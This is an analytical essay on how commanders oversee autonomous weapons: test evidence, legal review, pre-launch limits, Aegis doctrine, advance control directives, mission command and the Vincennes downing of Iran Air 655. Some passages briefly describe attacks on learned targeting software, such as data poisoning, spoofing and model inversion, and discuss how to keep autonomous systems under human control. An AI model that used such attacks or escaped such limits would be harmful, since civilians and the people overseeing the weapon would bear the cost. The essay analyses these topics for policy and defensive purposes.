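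According to Just Security's article, no testing regime can predict every outcome, especially against an adaptable enemy. An opponent who learns that a munition recognises launchers by their outline will change the outline, and the trial data will no longer match the launchers in the field. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, lists contextual variables separately from reliability issues among the risks of unintended harm. This separation is sensible because a weapon can be as reliable as its makers claim and still cause unintended harm if it is used in the wrong place.

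The stated conditions of use summarize where the test evidence applies, and they help a commander decide on the day whether to launch, wait or leave the weapon behind. They are useful only if someone in the field can check them. A unit can measure visibility, but a warning against "cluttered environments" is hard to check. CNA's questions also cover two documents that commanders might not think to ask for, a record of the conditions under which the weapon's approval lapses and a list of changes that would require new tests. That list should go to the people who use the weapon as well as to the office that bought it.

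### Failure modes, data history and software versions

A list of known failure modes helps a commander decide what precautions to take and what to tell the operator to watch for. The ICRC expects users to understand the risk of error and malfunction, possible tampering, and how the weapon reacts to deception such as spoofing, in which the enemy imitates a signal the weapon relies on. For the four munitions, the list might include attacking a decoy transmitter that imitates a military radar. The commander could then ask whether the enemy has such decoys and where they might put them, since a decoy next to a school would be more dangerous to civilians than one in a field.

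CNA's training questions go much further, covering whether "all commanders and users" can recognise about eight failures and attacks specific to AI. These include data poisoning (an enemy corrupts the examples from which the software learned), concept drift (the world changes until the learned patterns no longer fit it), catastrophic forgetting (new learning erases old) and model inversion (an attacker reconstructs the training data from the software). This list expects too much of commanders, because engineers should handle some of these problems. Commanders and operators should know what spoofing and drift look like, since both can show up in the field as odd behaviour. But data poisoning may show no sign until the weapon attacks the wrong thing, and model inversion is a security matter for the developer.

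The best protection against poisoned data is a record of where the data came from. CNA recommends that developers keep a chain of custody for training data and source code. It would include the names of everyone who changed them, all earlier versions, and a note of any open-source material of doubtful origin. Technical staff use this history to decide whether to accept the software. The commander needs only a sentence or two from it, mainly on which places, seasons and types of object the training examples cover. For example, a commander planning a winter operation in a forest should know if every training picture of a launcher came from a desert.

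The commander needs to know which software version each munition carries, because the test report and other documents apply only to the version they describe. If the test report describes version 3 and two of the four munitions carry version 4, the report covers only the other two. A munition with an old signal library might attack a type of radar that is no longer in the newer one because a neutral country had bought it. The operator can check the version numbers in a few minutes, and the commander then decides whether to use the munitions, hold them back or have their software reloaded.

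CNA's questions also include whether the weapon reached the force under a waiver of safety rules, ethics policies or testing, or through an accelerated purchase that skipped the usual steps. Wartime forces may have good reasons for such a purchase, but the commander has to know what was skipped. A missing cold-weather test, for example, does no harm in summer but matters if the weapon is still in use in winter.

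Training material helps a commander decide who may operate the weapon and who may authorise its use. Stumborg and colleagues ask whether the force requires and records training certificates, and whether users understand "brittleness", the tendency of narrow AI to fail abruptly outside the conditions it was built for. Similarly, Work warns commanders against expecting too much of AI when circumstances change. A certificate is weak evidence that someone understands brittleness if the course showed only successful demonstrations. Trainees would learn more from recordings of failed runs, particularly if instructors paused each one and asked what the weapon would do next.

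### What a legal review settles

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires member states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Work notes that American policy also requires a legal review. Lawyers carry out the review, which supports the decision to bring the weapon into service and the accompanying restrictions.

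A legal review assesses a weapon in its normal or expected circumstances, so a favourable review does not establish that a particular attack would be lawful. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon that attacks a certain type of enemy troop carrier. Even if the weapon itself is lawful, activating it where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger strikes would be an indiscriminate attack. The commander's legal adviser should therefore check the reviewer's assumptions as well as the conclusion. If the reviewer assumed open country with no civilian traffic, the approval gives little support for using the weapon near a road.

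The ICRC and Sari disagree about how much of the legal judgement people can finish before launch. The ICRC says people must finish all of it, because nobody intervenes afterwards and they cannot delegate legal determinations to machines. Sari replies that the duty to verify a target concerns the particular object under attack, and at launch there is no particular object yet. People can settle beforehand that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives, but the weapon has to determine whether the object in front of its sensor is a launcher or an ice-cream van. He argues that the ICRC's position implies that every autonomous weapon is unlawful, which the ICRC does not claim.

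Sari seems right that the weapon does some of the verifying, whatever one calls it. But he would still let people hand a verification task to a weapon only if the operator can anticipate how it will perform the task and account afterwards for how it did. In the ICRC's view, the commander must foresee the range of possible strikes, while in Sari's the commander must foresee how well the weapon checks each one. Both views require an error rate that holds for the place where the weapon will be used, so the legal dispute matters less for the commander's preparation than for drafting a treaty.

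### The pilot and the missile seeker

Pilots can fire a missile without knowing the equations behind its seeker, the device in the nose that finds the target, but they have to know what the seeker responds to and what interferes with it. The ICRC uses guided bombs to make this point. Someone who drops one has to know whether it steers by GPS or by laser, because smoke can defeat a laser and a false signal can defeat GPS. People who think commanders can leave the algorithm to specialists often compare them to pilots who don't understand the seeker. The comparison is partly fair, but it understates what pilots know.

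With a laser seeker, a pilot who has this rough knowledge can rely partly on common sense. Anyone who understands that the seeker follows a spot of light can guess that smoke is a problem. The failures of learned software are much harder to guess. Sari describes the SPICE-250, a munition made by the Israeli company Rafael. In one mode it learns the characteristics of target types before a strike and matches them against what its camera picks up. It classifies by proxy features, which stand in for the features that matter in law. Because commanders can't easily tell from the outside which proxies the software relies on, they can't easily predict which harmless objects share them and have to rely on test evidence.

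The probabilities for learned software may come from tests in surroundings unlike the battlefield, and without an explanation of why the software behaves as it does, nobody can tell how far they carry over. An explanation would be valuable mainly for that reason. The ICRC thinks that using a weapon whose output the user cannot understand, predict or explain amounts to blind firing. It also doubts that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects of complex swarms when the only available predictions are probabilities. This is a weaker objection, because commanders have always relied on probabilities. Work notes that half of the American bombs dropped on Germany in the Second World War fell more than 3,300 feet from the aim point.

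A commander must know something about a weapon's technology to identify the conditions that call for greater care. Fog, for example, calls for more care with a weapon that relies on a camera than with one that relies on a radar receiver. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that the technology matters less than these conditions. That is a useful corrective to arguments that condemn or approve all autonomous weapons at once, but commanders still need to know about the technology to apply it.

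The comparison with the pilot fails for systems that keep learning. Machine-learning systems need not do so, because engineers can train software, freeze it and release it unchanged. A frozen classifier behaves in service as the same version did in the same conditions under test. GIGA, a German research institute, therefore goes too far in claiming that machine-learning systems evolve unpredictably during deployment and so make earlier legal reviews meaningless. The claim is much stronger for a weapon that changes its own behaviour after launch, because the version that strikes may be one that nobody has tested. Better-informed staff would not solve this, since the knowledge the commander needs does not exist. The ICRC concludes that such weapons would probably be indiscriminate by nature.

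One workable compromise in CNA's questions is to let the system learn during an operation but not act on what it has learned until a person has evaluated it. CNA also asks whether the commander can limit learning during an operation, and whether the system can notify the commander when it alters its own code. Such a notice would be hard to use during an attack, because the commander would know that the test results no longer applied but not how the system would now behave.

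Software updates between missions cause a milder form of the same problem and are far more common. In Just Security's article, commanders are responsible for overseeing updates, testing weapons already in service and, where necessary, legal reviews of substantially altered systems. The ICRC calls for a new review when a change affects how the weapon selects or engages targets. That clearly covers a new signal in the munitions' library, but it might not cover a redesigned operator screen, which could still lead an operator to misread the confidence level. A force that receives updates every week cannot repeat the full trials each time, but it can keep a fixed set of recorded scenes, including every past failure, and test each new version on them before loading it. These tests catch old mistakes that have returned but can miss new ones.

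Even if the software is the version that passed its tests, its test figures may be wrong in unfamiliar surroundings. Staff can sometimes collect the missing evidence locally. They could fly the vehicle-hunting weapon's sensor over the area on an unarmed drone, record what the classifier flags, and have analysts check each detection against other intelligence. If it flags none of the first 300 civilian vehicles, the commander has local support for the 1% figure in that weather and at that time of day. If it flags six milk tankers, the commander has learned that it can mistake them for targets, which none of the documents mentioned.

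## Setting limits before the weapon is launched

Commanders guide a weapon that will later act alone mainly by setting limits before launch. An article in War on the Rocks, written with a Pacific war and unreliable communications in mind, places human judgement in the decision to authorise force, before anyone deploys the weapon.

The 2012 version of the U.S. Department of Defense directive required only that weapons complete their engagements in a time frame consistent with what the commander and operator intended. The 2023 version adds a geographic area and "other relevant environmental and operational constraints". These limits work only if the weapon stays within them, and Scharre (2023) noticed that the wording on this point has softened. Testing now has to "provide sufficient confidence" that the weapon will behave as required, rather than "ensure" it. The new wording is weaker but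 more realistic, since no test can guarantee what a weapon will do.

### What each limit controls

The four loitering munitions over the valley were limited to two types of radar, that valley, 60 minutes and four attacks. A commander can also set conditions that end the mission early.

The target type determines what a weapon may attack. For the munitions, it is a list of radar signals. The list does not specify who owns a radar, whether it is guiding missiles at that moment, or who is standing next to it. If the enemy has three types of radar and one resembles a civilian type, leaving that one off the list protects civilians but leaves the helicopters exposed to that radar.

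The area determines where a weapon may strike, but other people can still enter it after launch. The weapon can also harm people outside the area. Suppose a munition's navigation can be wrong by 100 metres and its fragments can injure people 150 metres away. If it attacks a target that it calculates to be just inside the boundary, it could injure someone 250 metres outside. To protect the people outside a valley 10 kilometres long and 4 wide, the operator would have to program a boundary 250 metres further in on every side, which reduces the search area by about 17%.

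A time limit restricts how far conditions can drift from the ones the commander studied. But if the helicopters leave 40 minutes late, munitions with a 60-minute limit will cover only the first 20 minutes of the crossing. The commander would prefer a limit such as "until the last helicopter is across", but a munition would have to receive a message when that happens. Someone also has to decide whether the sixtieth minute is the deadline for starting the dive or for hitting the target.

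A cap on the number of attacks limits the total damage without making any single attack more accurate. The vehicle classifier described earlier flagged about 20 vehicles in the area with few targets, and half of them were harmless. A cap of four would cut the expected number of wrong strikes from about ten to about two, but half the strikes would still be wrong. A cap also has to hold when the munitions cannot contact each other, so a commander who has four munitions and wants at most two attacks must keep two on the ground. The problem would be worse in the forces that Hepworth and colleagues imagine, where a machine splits up its mission and delegates the parts to other machines, because every split would have to divide the cap too.

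A commander can set conditions that end the mission, which let the weapon respond to changes that nobody can report to it. For example, it could stop searching if it loses satellite navigation or detects a friendly radar's identification signal. But the weapon needs a sensor that can detect each condition, so "stop if civilians gather near the radar" is useless in a munition that detects only radar signals. An armed drone also can't stop in mid-air, so the commander has to choose before launch where it goes next.

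These limits affect each other, and a rough calculation can show which one to tighten. Let ρ be the number of harmless lookalikes per square kilometre at launch, A the search area, λ the number that arrive each hour and T the length of the search in hours. The weapon may then come across

ρA + λT

lookalikes. Suppose the vehicle-hunting weapon searches 40 square kilometres for an hour. There is one milk tanker for every 20 square kilometres, and three more arrive each hour on a road at the northern end and stay there. The weapon may come across five. Halving the time reduces this to 3.5, and leaving out the southern half of the area reduces it to four. Leaving out the northern half, with the road, reduces it to one. A commander who knows where the traffic is can therefore gain more from moving the boundary than from shortening the mission.

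### Doctrine statements on Aegis ships

Aegis, the American ship-defence system, is the best-known case of commanders setting such limits for a weapon that may have to act faster than they can. The US Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) describes it as automated from detection to kill, with a radar that can track more than 100 targets. No crew could assess that many targets one at a time during a raid, so the ship's commander approves "doctrine statements" in advance. Each statement describes a kind of contact (an object detected by the ship's sensors) and specifies how the system should respond and how automated that response should be.

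The Department of Defense's *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a specification for naval combat system manuals, describes doctrine as something people enter by hand to select and adjust the system's automated reactions to threats and tactical conditions. The manuals must also help a crew develop doctrine for its own ship. For each main mission, such as air defence or anti-submarine warfare, they should describe what the system can and cannot do in manual, semiautomatic and automatic modes. Broadly, in manual mode people carry out the steps themselves, in semiautomatic mode the system prepares an engagement for a person to order, and in automatic mode it fires unless someone stops it.

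An invented doctrine statement shows the choices involved. It might tell the system to fire automatically at any contact that

- is within 20 nautical miles and approaching the ship,
- flies below 300 feet,
- moves faster than 500 knots, and
- sends no friendly identification signal.

A missile just above that speed covers 20 nautical miles in under two and a half minutes. If ten arrived together and an officer needed 30 seconds to decide on each, the officer would have time to decide on only four before the missiles hit.

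The statement covers a missile skimming the sea and excludes an airliner at 30,000 feet. But it also covers a friendly jet that comes in low and fast with a broken transponder, and excludes an attack drone that cruises at 100 knots. The commander could approve a second statement for slow, low contacts, but many helicopters and light aircraft would fit it too. A sensible commander might have the system fire automatically under the first statement and wait for a person's order under the second, since slower contacts leave more time to decide.

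Aegis and Patriot run on fixed if-then rules, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026). The same input always produces the same output, and engineers can trace why. This is a considerable advantage over software that learned to recognise targets from examples. Before a ship sails, its crew could test a new rule on recorded tracks and see which ones would trigger a shot.

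The input is less predictable than the rule. If the radar confuses two aircraft and gives one the speed of the other, the system will apply its rule correctly to a contact that does not exist. People can make the same kind of mistake. The crew of the Vincennes, an Aegis ship, themselves decided to fire based on a false picture of the situation. Doctrine is also limited by what its writers expected. The manuals have to cover the ship's first response to "any normally expected threat", but an enemy will look for threats the writers did not expect.

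Aegis commanders can correct some of these mistakes because they are on board. Robert Work points out in his CNAS paper that Aegis and Patriot can revert quickly to human control, which is especially important when friendly aircraft are flying in the defended airspace. The defended area also moves with the ship, so the people who approved the doctrine can see much of what it applies to. Commanders have none of these advantages with a weapon that travels away from them.

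### Three weapons that search alone

In a US Army War College monograph on employing autonomous weapons, Deveraux (2026) examines three lasting missions: protecting a ship or base, denying terrain to the enemy, and attacking critical targets. The CAPTOR mine denied terrain under water, while the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile (TASM) and LOCAAS were designed to attack critical targets. All three weapons were single-use, so the number of attacks could not exceed the number of weapons. They differed in which of the other limits constrained them most.

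| | CAPTOR | TASM | LOCAAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target type | Submarines with a hostile acoustic signature | Ships found by radar | Objects that match an approved library |
| Area | Water around a fixed point | Everywhere the target could have sailed | 62 square miles at its full range of 70 miles, more if closer |
| Time | Open-ended once active | Until the fuel runs out | Until the fuel runs out |
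| Main protection for others | Almost nothing civilian in the area | Few other ships near the target | The target library |
| Outcome | In service from 1979 | In service from the early 1980s, never used in combat | Tested, never fielded |

The CAPTOR mine had the loosest time limit but the lowest risk, mainly because of where it lay. *The Principles of Mission Command Applied to Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Michael, 2020) applies the same reasoning on land to the South Korean SGR-A1 sentry gun, which is unlikely to encounter civilians in the demilitarised zone. (South Korea says that a person supervises the gun, though some documents describe it as fully autonomous.) But a place may not stay empty. A mine that was safe in 1979 could endanger an underwater survey vehicle today, and the lack of a time limit would then matter a great deal.

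The TASM had to search a growing area because its target kept moving. A ship with top speed v that was last seen t hours ago can be anywhere in a circle of area π(vt)². The table gives the result for a ship moving at 30 knots, assuming that other ships are scattered at random with an average of one per 1,000 square nautical miles.

| Delay | Furthest distance (nautical miles) | Area (square nautical miles) | Other ships expected | Chance of at least one |
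|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 7.5 | 177 | 0.18 | 16% |
| 30 minutes | 15 | 707 | 0.71 | 51% |
| 60 minutes | 30 | 2,827 | 2.8 | 94% |

The expected number of other ships grows with the square of the delay. The chance of meeting at least one grows almost as fast at first, then levels off as it approaches 100%. If a commander waits 15 minutes, the target will probably be the only ship in the search area, but after an hour other ships will almost certainly be there too.

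Work describes the TASM's search area as growing from the moment of launch, but the commander should count from the last sighting. If a patrol aircraft saw the ship 20 minutes before launch and the missile flies for 30, the ship has had 50 minutes to move, and the area is 1,963 square nautical miles instead of 707. A captain who suspects an attack will probably turn, but if the commander is confident that the ship has stayed within 30 degrees of a known heading, the area after an hour shrinks to a sixth, or 471 square nautical miles, and the chance of another ship in it falls from 94% to 38%.

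LOCAAS had the opposite problem, because at its full range of 70 miles it had only enough fuel left to search 62 square miles. If it flew at 200 miles an hour towards a missile launcher 70 miles away, the flight would take 21 minutes. A launcher moving at 20 miles an hour could travel seven miles in that time, so it could be anywhere within about 154 square miles, and LOCAAS could search only 40% of that area. To make a hit likely, the commander would have to send more munitions and accept a larger total search area. Pentagon leaders worried most about unintended engagements in that situation.

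Launching from closer would reduce the uncertainty, but Work notes that LOCAAS could then use its leftover fuel to search a larger area. The weapon's physical limits would therefore restrict the search least when the commander needed the least searching. A commander should set the search area based on what is known about the target and treat the fuel limit only as a backup.

Newer weapons can be allowed to search a larger area if they are limited to a narrower type of target. Michael describes the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile, which recognises enemy warships from their image, infrared and radar profiles and other sensor data. Its commander can accept more shipping in the search area than a TASM commander could, but only if the missile can reliably tell a destroyer from a tanker in that day's weather and traffic.

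### Advance control directives

Each limit so far is a number, a list or a boundary. Kate Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, wants commanders to set out their thinking beforehand in a fuller document, called an advance control directive. She proposes this for three situations in which a person cannot follow events as they happen: many systems act in parallel, one system acts too fast, or one acts so slowly that its supervisor's attention wanders.

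Setting limits before launch is modelled on the advance care directive in medicine. Patients began using these directives in the 1970s to refuse, in advance, treatments such as tube feeding near the end of life, when they could no longer speak for themselves. A directive carries more legal weight if the patient was well informed and discussed it repeatedly with doctors than if it followed a single conversation. By the same reasoning, commanders who sign on the basis of partial or misleading information have not really authorised what the weapon does.

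The commander prepares the directive with legal advisers, experts in simulation and decision science, engineers and people with operational experience. They run the weapon through simulated missions, slowed down or sped up to a pace humans can follow, and decide what it should do at each point. The commander who signs the directive needs to know the weapon intimately. More senior leaders need a summary of the main decision points, and Devitt suggests that the higher commander should accept ultimate responsibility for the deployment.

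The document has nine suggested parts. Three describe the weapon, the conditions in which it can operate, and the types of mission the directive authorises. Another three cover the legal framework, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and who, including the manufacturer, is responsible for which behaviour. The last three cover safety procedures, what to do about a damaged machine, and what the machine must record. Devitt also wants the team to consider failures to act. For example, an uncrewed vessel on a secret mission might pass a stranded boat, and someone has to decide beforehand whether the vessel should help, which would reveal its position.

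Once launched, the weapon compares what its sensors detect with the scenarios in the directive and carries out the action authorised for the closest one. It can adjust to some changes, such as an unexpected loss of fuel that shortens its range, but it cannot reverse its choice or depart from the authorised actions. When contact resumes, it reports what it did.

Devitt does not specify what the weapon should do in the hardest case, when no scenario fits. Such cases will be common. Ten yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the link works, whether the enemy has moved and whether it is raining, produce 1,024 combinations, and no team will discuss them all. A directive therefore needs a default for every situation it doesn't cover. For the munitions in the valley, this could be to break off, fly to an empty area and come down there. The enemy could then try to create an unfamiliar situation to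 trigger the default and protect its radars. A commander who makes "carry on" the default to prevent this authorises attacks in situations that nobody considered.

Devitt acknowledges that medicine's experience with advance care directives gives reason for caution. The directives have helped some patients, including people with dementia and elderly New Yorkers during the COVID-19 pandemic. But she writes that a wealth of evidence shows them failing to affect the outcomes that matter, citing a two-page opinion piece that Morrison published in the *Journal of Palliative Medicine* in 2020. Conditions near the end of life change quickly, and patients rarely discuss the possibilities in enough depth. Devitt replies that designers can restrict machines to fewer functions than a human life involves.

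That reply is fair for her less controversial examples, such as robots that search a collapsed mine, but it is weaker for weapons. When a care directive doesn't fit the circumstances, a relative or doctor interprets it in light of what the patient valued, but no one can do this for a weapon that is out of contact. The patient also accepts risks to his or her own body, while a weapon endangers people near the target who haven't agreed to the risk.

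The planning process may be more valuable than the document, because someone would have to compare the test conditions with the valley. Simulators can also help find gaps. Devitt describes a tool for an American military wargame that delays messages, corrupts data and adds errors to sensor readings. Given this bad information, the simulated subordinates carry out orders in ways the commander did not intend. The tool still needs development before anyone can validate it, but a directive that worked under these conditions would deserve more confidence than one tested only with perfect information.

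### Can a machine follow a commander's intent?

Mission command handles unforeseen events differently, since subordinates who know the purpose of a mission can change the method when the plan fails. Michael quotes the Prussian general Helmuth von Moltke, who wanted subordinates to act as their superior would wish even when he had no time to tell them. Devitt supports mission command with an example from the Falklands War, where a detailed plan in fixed phases nearly led the British to disaster at Goose Green.

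The US Army introduced the term "mission command" into its doctrine in 2003 and now lists seven principles for it. *Mission Command and Armed Robotic Systems Command and Control* (Bunker, 2020) assessed whether machines could meet them. The table gives Bunker's verdicts as Hepworth and colleagues report them.

| Principle | What it means among people | Can a machine meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Training has prepared subordinates for the task | Yes |
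| Mutual trust | Leaders and subordinates rely on each other after shared experience | No |
| Shared understanding | They see the problem and surroundings in the same way | Yes and no |
| Commander's intent | They know the purpose and the desired end state | Yes and no |
| Mission orders | Orders state the result and leave the method open | Yes and no |
| Disciplined initiative | Subordinates follow orders until the orders no longer fit, then act within the intent | Yes and no |
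| Risk acceptance | They take risks that the mission justifies | Yes |

Michael, a US Air Force major who wrote his monograph at an Army staff college, argues for extending all seven to autonomous weapons because every American service already understands mission command and it keeps the commander as the ultimate decision-maker. The commander's tolerance for risk shapes the intent and the orders, which set how much initiative the weapon has. In Michael's terms, a weapon on a short tether works closely with a person, who can interpret the intent for it. For a weapon on a long tether, engineers would have to program in the intent, the rules of engagement and the law of war, along with the logic to judge whether an attack is legal. He also expects that weapons with little human oversight would need much more testing.

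Some of this work is under way. The US Army's *Army Futures leveraging mission command for effective Soldier, robot teams* describes a programme to bring robots into the "intent, trust and understanding cycle", so that soldiers don't have to spend most of their attention operating them. Hepworth and colleagues see JSwarm, a language for guiding swarms, as a first step towards putting the phrases of military doctrine into a form a computer can process. JSwarm borrows its structure from Jingulu, an Australian Aboriginal language.

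Bunker objects that mission command is meant only for command between humans. Machines do not feel fear or comradeship and do not understand honour or self-sacrifice. According to the Association of the US Army (AUSA), which published his paper, he notes that no military theorist imagined armed robots and wants a full review of how they would fit the doctrine.

His point about how much the method requires of people is consistent with the history. Michael writes that German and Prussian officers trained for three years, served for a time as non-commissioned officers and passed difficult standard examinations. The Marine Corps Association's *Decentralized Decision Making* attributes the strength of the German system to relationships, mutual trust and close knowledge of each other's abilities. Short orders were enough because the sender and the receiver had already agreed on so much.

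The missing emotions seem less important than this missing agreement. A commander needs a munition to detect when its orders no longer make sense, but does not need it to be brave. Disciplined initiative depends on that ability, and software has the most trouble with it because situations that the orders don't cover are often ones that the designers did not foresee. Michael reports two related warnings from the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel. A system may not detect that its surroundings have degraded its performance, and so may overstate its confidence. Humans and machines may also have little mutual understanding of their common goals.

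People can easily mistake a machine's habits for understanding. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that always follows the platoon sergeant. The soldiers think it has bonded with him and treat it like the unit's dog, but in fact a quirk in its training has made it favour a familiar beacon. The mistake is harmless with a supply vehicle, but with a weapon it could lead a commander to give a shorter order and looser limits than the software can safely handle.

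Bunker's "yes" on risk acceptance also looks too generous. A machine can calculate a 10% chance of hitting a civilian vehicle and compare it with a threshold, but the commander still has to choose the threshold, because deciding whether the mission justifies the risk is a legal and moral judgement.

Hepworth and colleagues answer part of the objection. They agree that trust cannot be mutual and replace it with the commander's confidence in a machine that has performed reliably. Under their approach, designers would shape the machine's choices through constraints and preferences that reflect the commander's own legal and ethical bounds, and commanders would train with it to learn its limitations. They do not try to predict every action, which they think may be impossible. The approach could work well for a vehicle choosing a route, but for a weapon it gives up some of the foresight that the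 commander's legal judgement depends on, unless the constraints are strict enough to make every permitted attack acceptable.

Devitt also calls her proposal "meaningful human command", but her directives differ from mission orders, which are short because human subordinates can fill the gaps. She expects orders for machines to be more analytical than orders for people and to spell out many more options and authorised paths. A machine that needs every gap filled in advance is following a detailed plan, even if doctrine calls it something else.

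The two approaches can be combined if the weapon may use the commander's intent to restrict its attacks further but never to override a limit. Suppose a munition's instructions include the mission's purpose, protecting the helicopters, and the time by which the last one should have crossed. If a radar comes on after that time, the munition could hold back even though the target type, area and time limit all permit a strike. It could not use the same purpose to justify crossing the river to attack a radar near the town. Misinterpreting the mission could therefore not add to the places or objects the weapon might strike. It could still expose a late helicopter to a radar the munition had left alone, but the commander could weigh that risk before launch.

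## Following events while the weapon operates

The limits on the four munitions are based on what the commander expected to happen in the valley. Once the munitions are in the air, the commander has to find out whether events match those expectations. Safety researchers call this kind of knowledge situation awareness. Mica Endsley, an American engineer who later became chief scientist of the US Air Force, gave the standard account in the journal *Human Factors* in 1995. She divided situation awareness into three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and anticipating what will happen next.

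A pilot can see some of what is happening from the cockpit, but the commander of an autonomous weapon gets nearly all of this information through a data link, a screen or another person. It can go missing or change at each point.

### What the commander needs to see

To follow what is happening, the commander needs to know each munition's position, remaining flight time and mode, such as searching, tracking a signal or diving. Mode matters because one munition may be circling while another, at almost the same spot on the map, is five seconds from a strike.

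Every report also needs a timestamp. At 100 knots a munition flies about two kilometres in 40 seconds, which is half the width of the valley, so a dot that is 40 seconds old may be on the wrong side of the river. If contact stops, the screen could replace the dot with a circle that grows to cover everywhere the munition might have gone. After five minutes the circle would cover the whole valley, showing the operator that the munition could be anywhere in it.

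Operators can't tell what a lack of reports means unless the designers have planned for it. If the munitions report only when they find a radar, an hour without reports could mean that they have found none or that the link failed in the second minute. If the munitions also sent a short signal every few seconds, the operator could tell whether the link was still working.

The commander needs to know how a munition has classified the signal it is tracking, with what confidence, and what the next most likely match is. The message "military radar, 90%" is more useful with "civilian weather radar, 8%" added, because the intelligence officer knows that the airfield has a weather radar and can check whether the signal comes from its position. The 90% is meaningful only if testers have shown that about nine in ten signals with that score came from military radars. Even then, the figure could be too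 high in a valley with more civilian radars than the test range had.

To anticipate events, the operator needs a forecast of what the munition will do next, when, and what would change it. A message such as "dive begins in 25 seconds unless the signal stops" lets the operator compare the munition's next action with the position of a friendly unit on the road. The commander also needs forecasts about the mission. If the helicopters are running late, someone should notice half an hour beforehand that the munitions will run out of fuel before the last helicopter crosses.

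The munitions detect only radar signals, so people and other sensors have to report most changes in the area, such as a column of refugees on the road. Someone then has to combine these reports with what the munitions detect.

| Level | From the munition | From elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Perceive | Position, mode and remaining flight time, each with the time of the report | Positions of helicopters, friendly troops and civilians |
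| Understand | Type of radar matched, confidence, next most likely match | Whether a friendly or civilian radar of a similar type is nearby |
| Anticipate | Next action, when it will happen and what would change it | Where the helicopters, troops and civilians will be by then |

Simonetti and Tripodi (2020), in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, warn that a live picture of the battlefield can make war look more certain than it is, and that it tempts senior commanders to direct individual units themselves. For example, a general who can watch all four munitions may start giving orders to one of them while nobody checks whether the helicopters have left.

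### What the crew of the Vincennes believed

The downing of Iran Air Flight 655 provides unusually good evidence about situation awareness because the USS Vincennes recorded what its sensors detected. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's team compared those recordings with the crew's testimony for the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

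On 3 July 1988 the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport. The flight was 27 minutes late and its route took it towards the ship. About seven minutes after take-off, Captain Will Rogers fired two missiles at the airliner. By then, the crew's account of the aircraft differed greatly from the recordings.

| | Ship's recordings | Crew's reports |
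|---|---|---|
| Transponder | One code throughout, of a kind that civilian aircraft use | Also a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Altitude | Rising, and 12,950 feet when the first missile left the ship | Falling during the last 20 to 30 seconds before the decision to fire |
| Speed | 385 knots at launch | 445 knots, in the report after the attack |
| Route | Inside its 20-mile-wide airway, about 3.4 miles from the centre | Off its route and moving into an attack position |

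The error about the transponder probably began because the operator assumed his equipment would automatically follow the aircraft he selected. Aircraft carry a system called identification friend or foe (IFF), which answers a radio challenge with a code. The operator selected the airliner on his console as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol on his screen moved with the airliner, but the equipment kept sending challenges to the area around the airport because he had to adjust it by hand to follow an aircraft. A military aircraft on the ground there probably answered, and the weather that day carried radio signals unusually far. The operator then announced a possible F-14.

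The error about altitude is harder to explain. The captain received correct altitudes until the airliner was about 15 nautical miles away. Then the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed on reports about aircraft, began calling out that it was descending, although his console showed it climbing. He may have swapped altitude and range when he read the console, or called out ranges that others took for altitudes.

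Two Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which someone who is sure of what is happening unconsciously distorts new information to fit. The coordinator was sure that an F-14 was attacking, and attacking aircraft dive. Memory was also unreliable. One supervisor recalled seeing the aircraft at 7,800 feet, but it did not pass through that altitude until 33 seconds after the first missile hit, as it fell into the sea.

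Endsley's levels suggest that people first gather facts, then interpret them, then look ahead. On the Vincennes this order was partly reversed, because a belief about what the aircraft was changed what people thought they saw. Similarly, an early label such as "enemy radar" may affect how the munitions commander's staff read every later report.

Some people had a better idea of what the aircraft was. One officer on the Vincennes called out that it might be a commercial flight, and the captain raised his hand to acknowledge him. The captain of the USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away, judged that the aircraft was no threat to his ship. He noted that it was at 11,000 feet, was emitting no radar signals and would not pass close to him. His judgement was easier because nobody was shooting at the Sides and the aircraft was not heading for it.

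### Overloaded people or a poor display

General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, emphasised the human failure. The captain's main adviser on air threats passed on the reports of descent without looking at the console directly in front of him, which showed the correct altitude. He later explained that he "had no reason to doubt them". Crist wanted to send him a letter of censure. Time, summarising early leaks from the inquiry, also reported that the blame fell on the men operating the machines.

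A great deal of evidence indicates that these people were overloaded. One of the ship's guns had jammed, so the crew turned the ship hard at 30 knots to aim the other, and books and loose equipment fell from the desks. So many people were using the internal voice circuit that it was hard to get a message across. Rogers was directing the gun battle, and he decided to fire on the aircraft three minutes and 40 seconds after first hearing that it might be a threat.

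The case against the display is also strong. Rogers and his senior officers followed the battle on four large screens, which could show an aircraft's position, course and speed but not its current altitude. An operator had labelled the airliner "F-14" on these screens, so everyone saw a doubtful inference presented as fact. The airway was 20 miles wide, but the screens showed it as a single line, slightly out of place. Rogers thought it suspicious that the aircraft was three or four miles from the centre, and the display probably made that distance seem more significant than it was.

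Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, tried a mock-up of the system and concluded that a captain needed a way to separate crucial data from the rest. He wanted the large screens to show altitude, or at least the words "ascending" or "descending". Fogarty made a similar recommendation and asked the Navy to find a way for the IFF challenge to follow whichever aircraft the operator had selected.

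Crowe also opposed the letter of censure, and the defense secretary, Frank Carlucci, had it withdrawn. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, Carlucci promised psychological testing for Aegis operators and changes to the displays.

The display explains more than Crist allowed. An officer who has to compare a spoken report with a number on another screen, in under a minute and during a gun battle, will sometimes fail to do it. It is less clear that a better display would have saved the airliner. Crist thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it, because the aircraft would still have taken off from a military airfield, flown straight at the ship and ignored its warnings. Fogarty took a middle view, that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in his own system.

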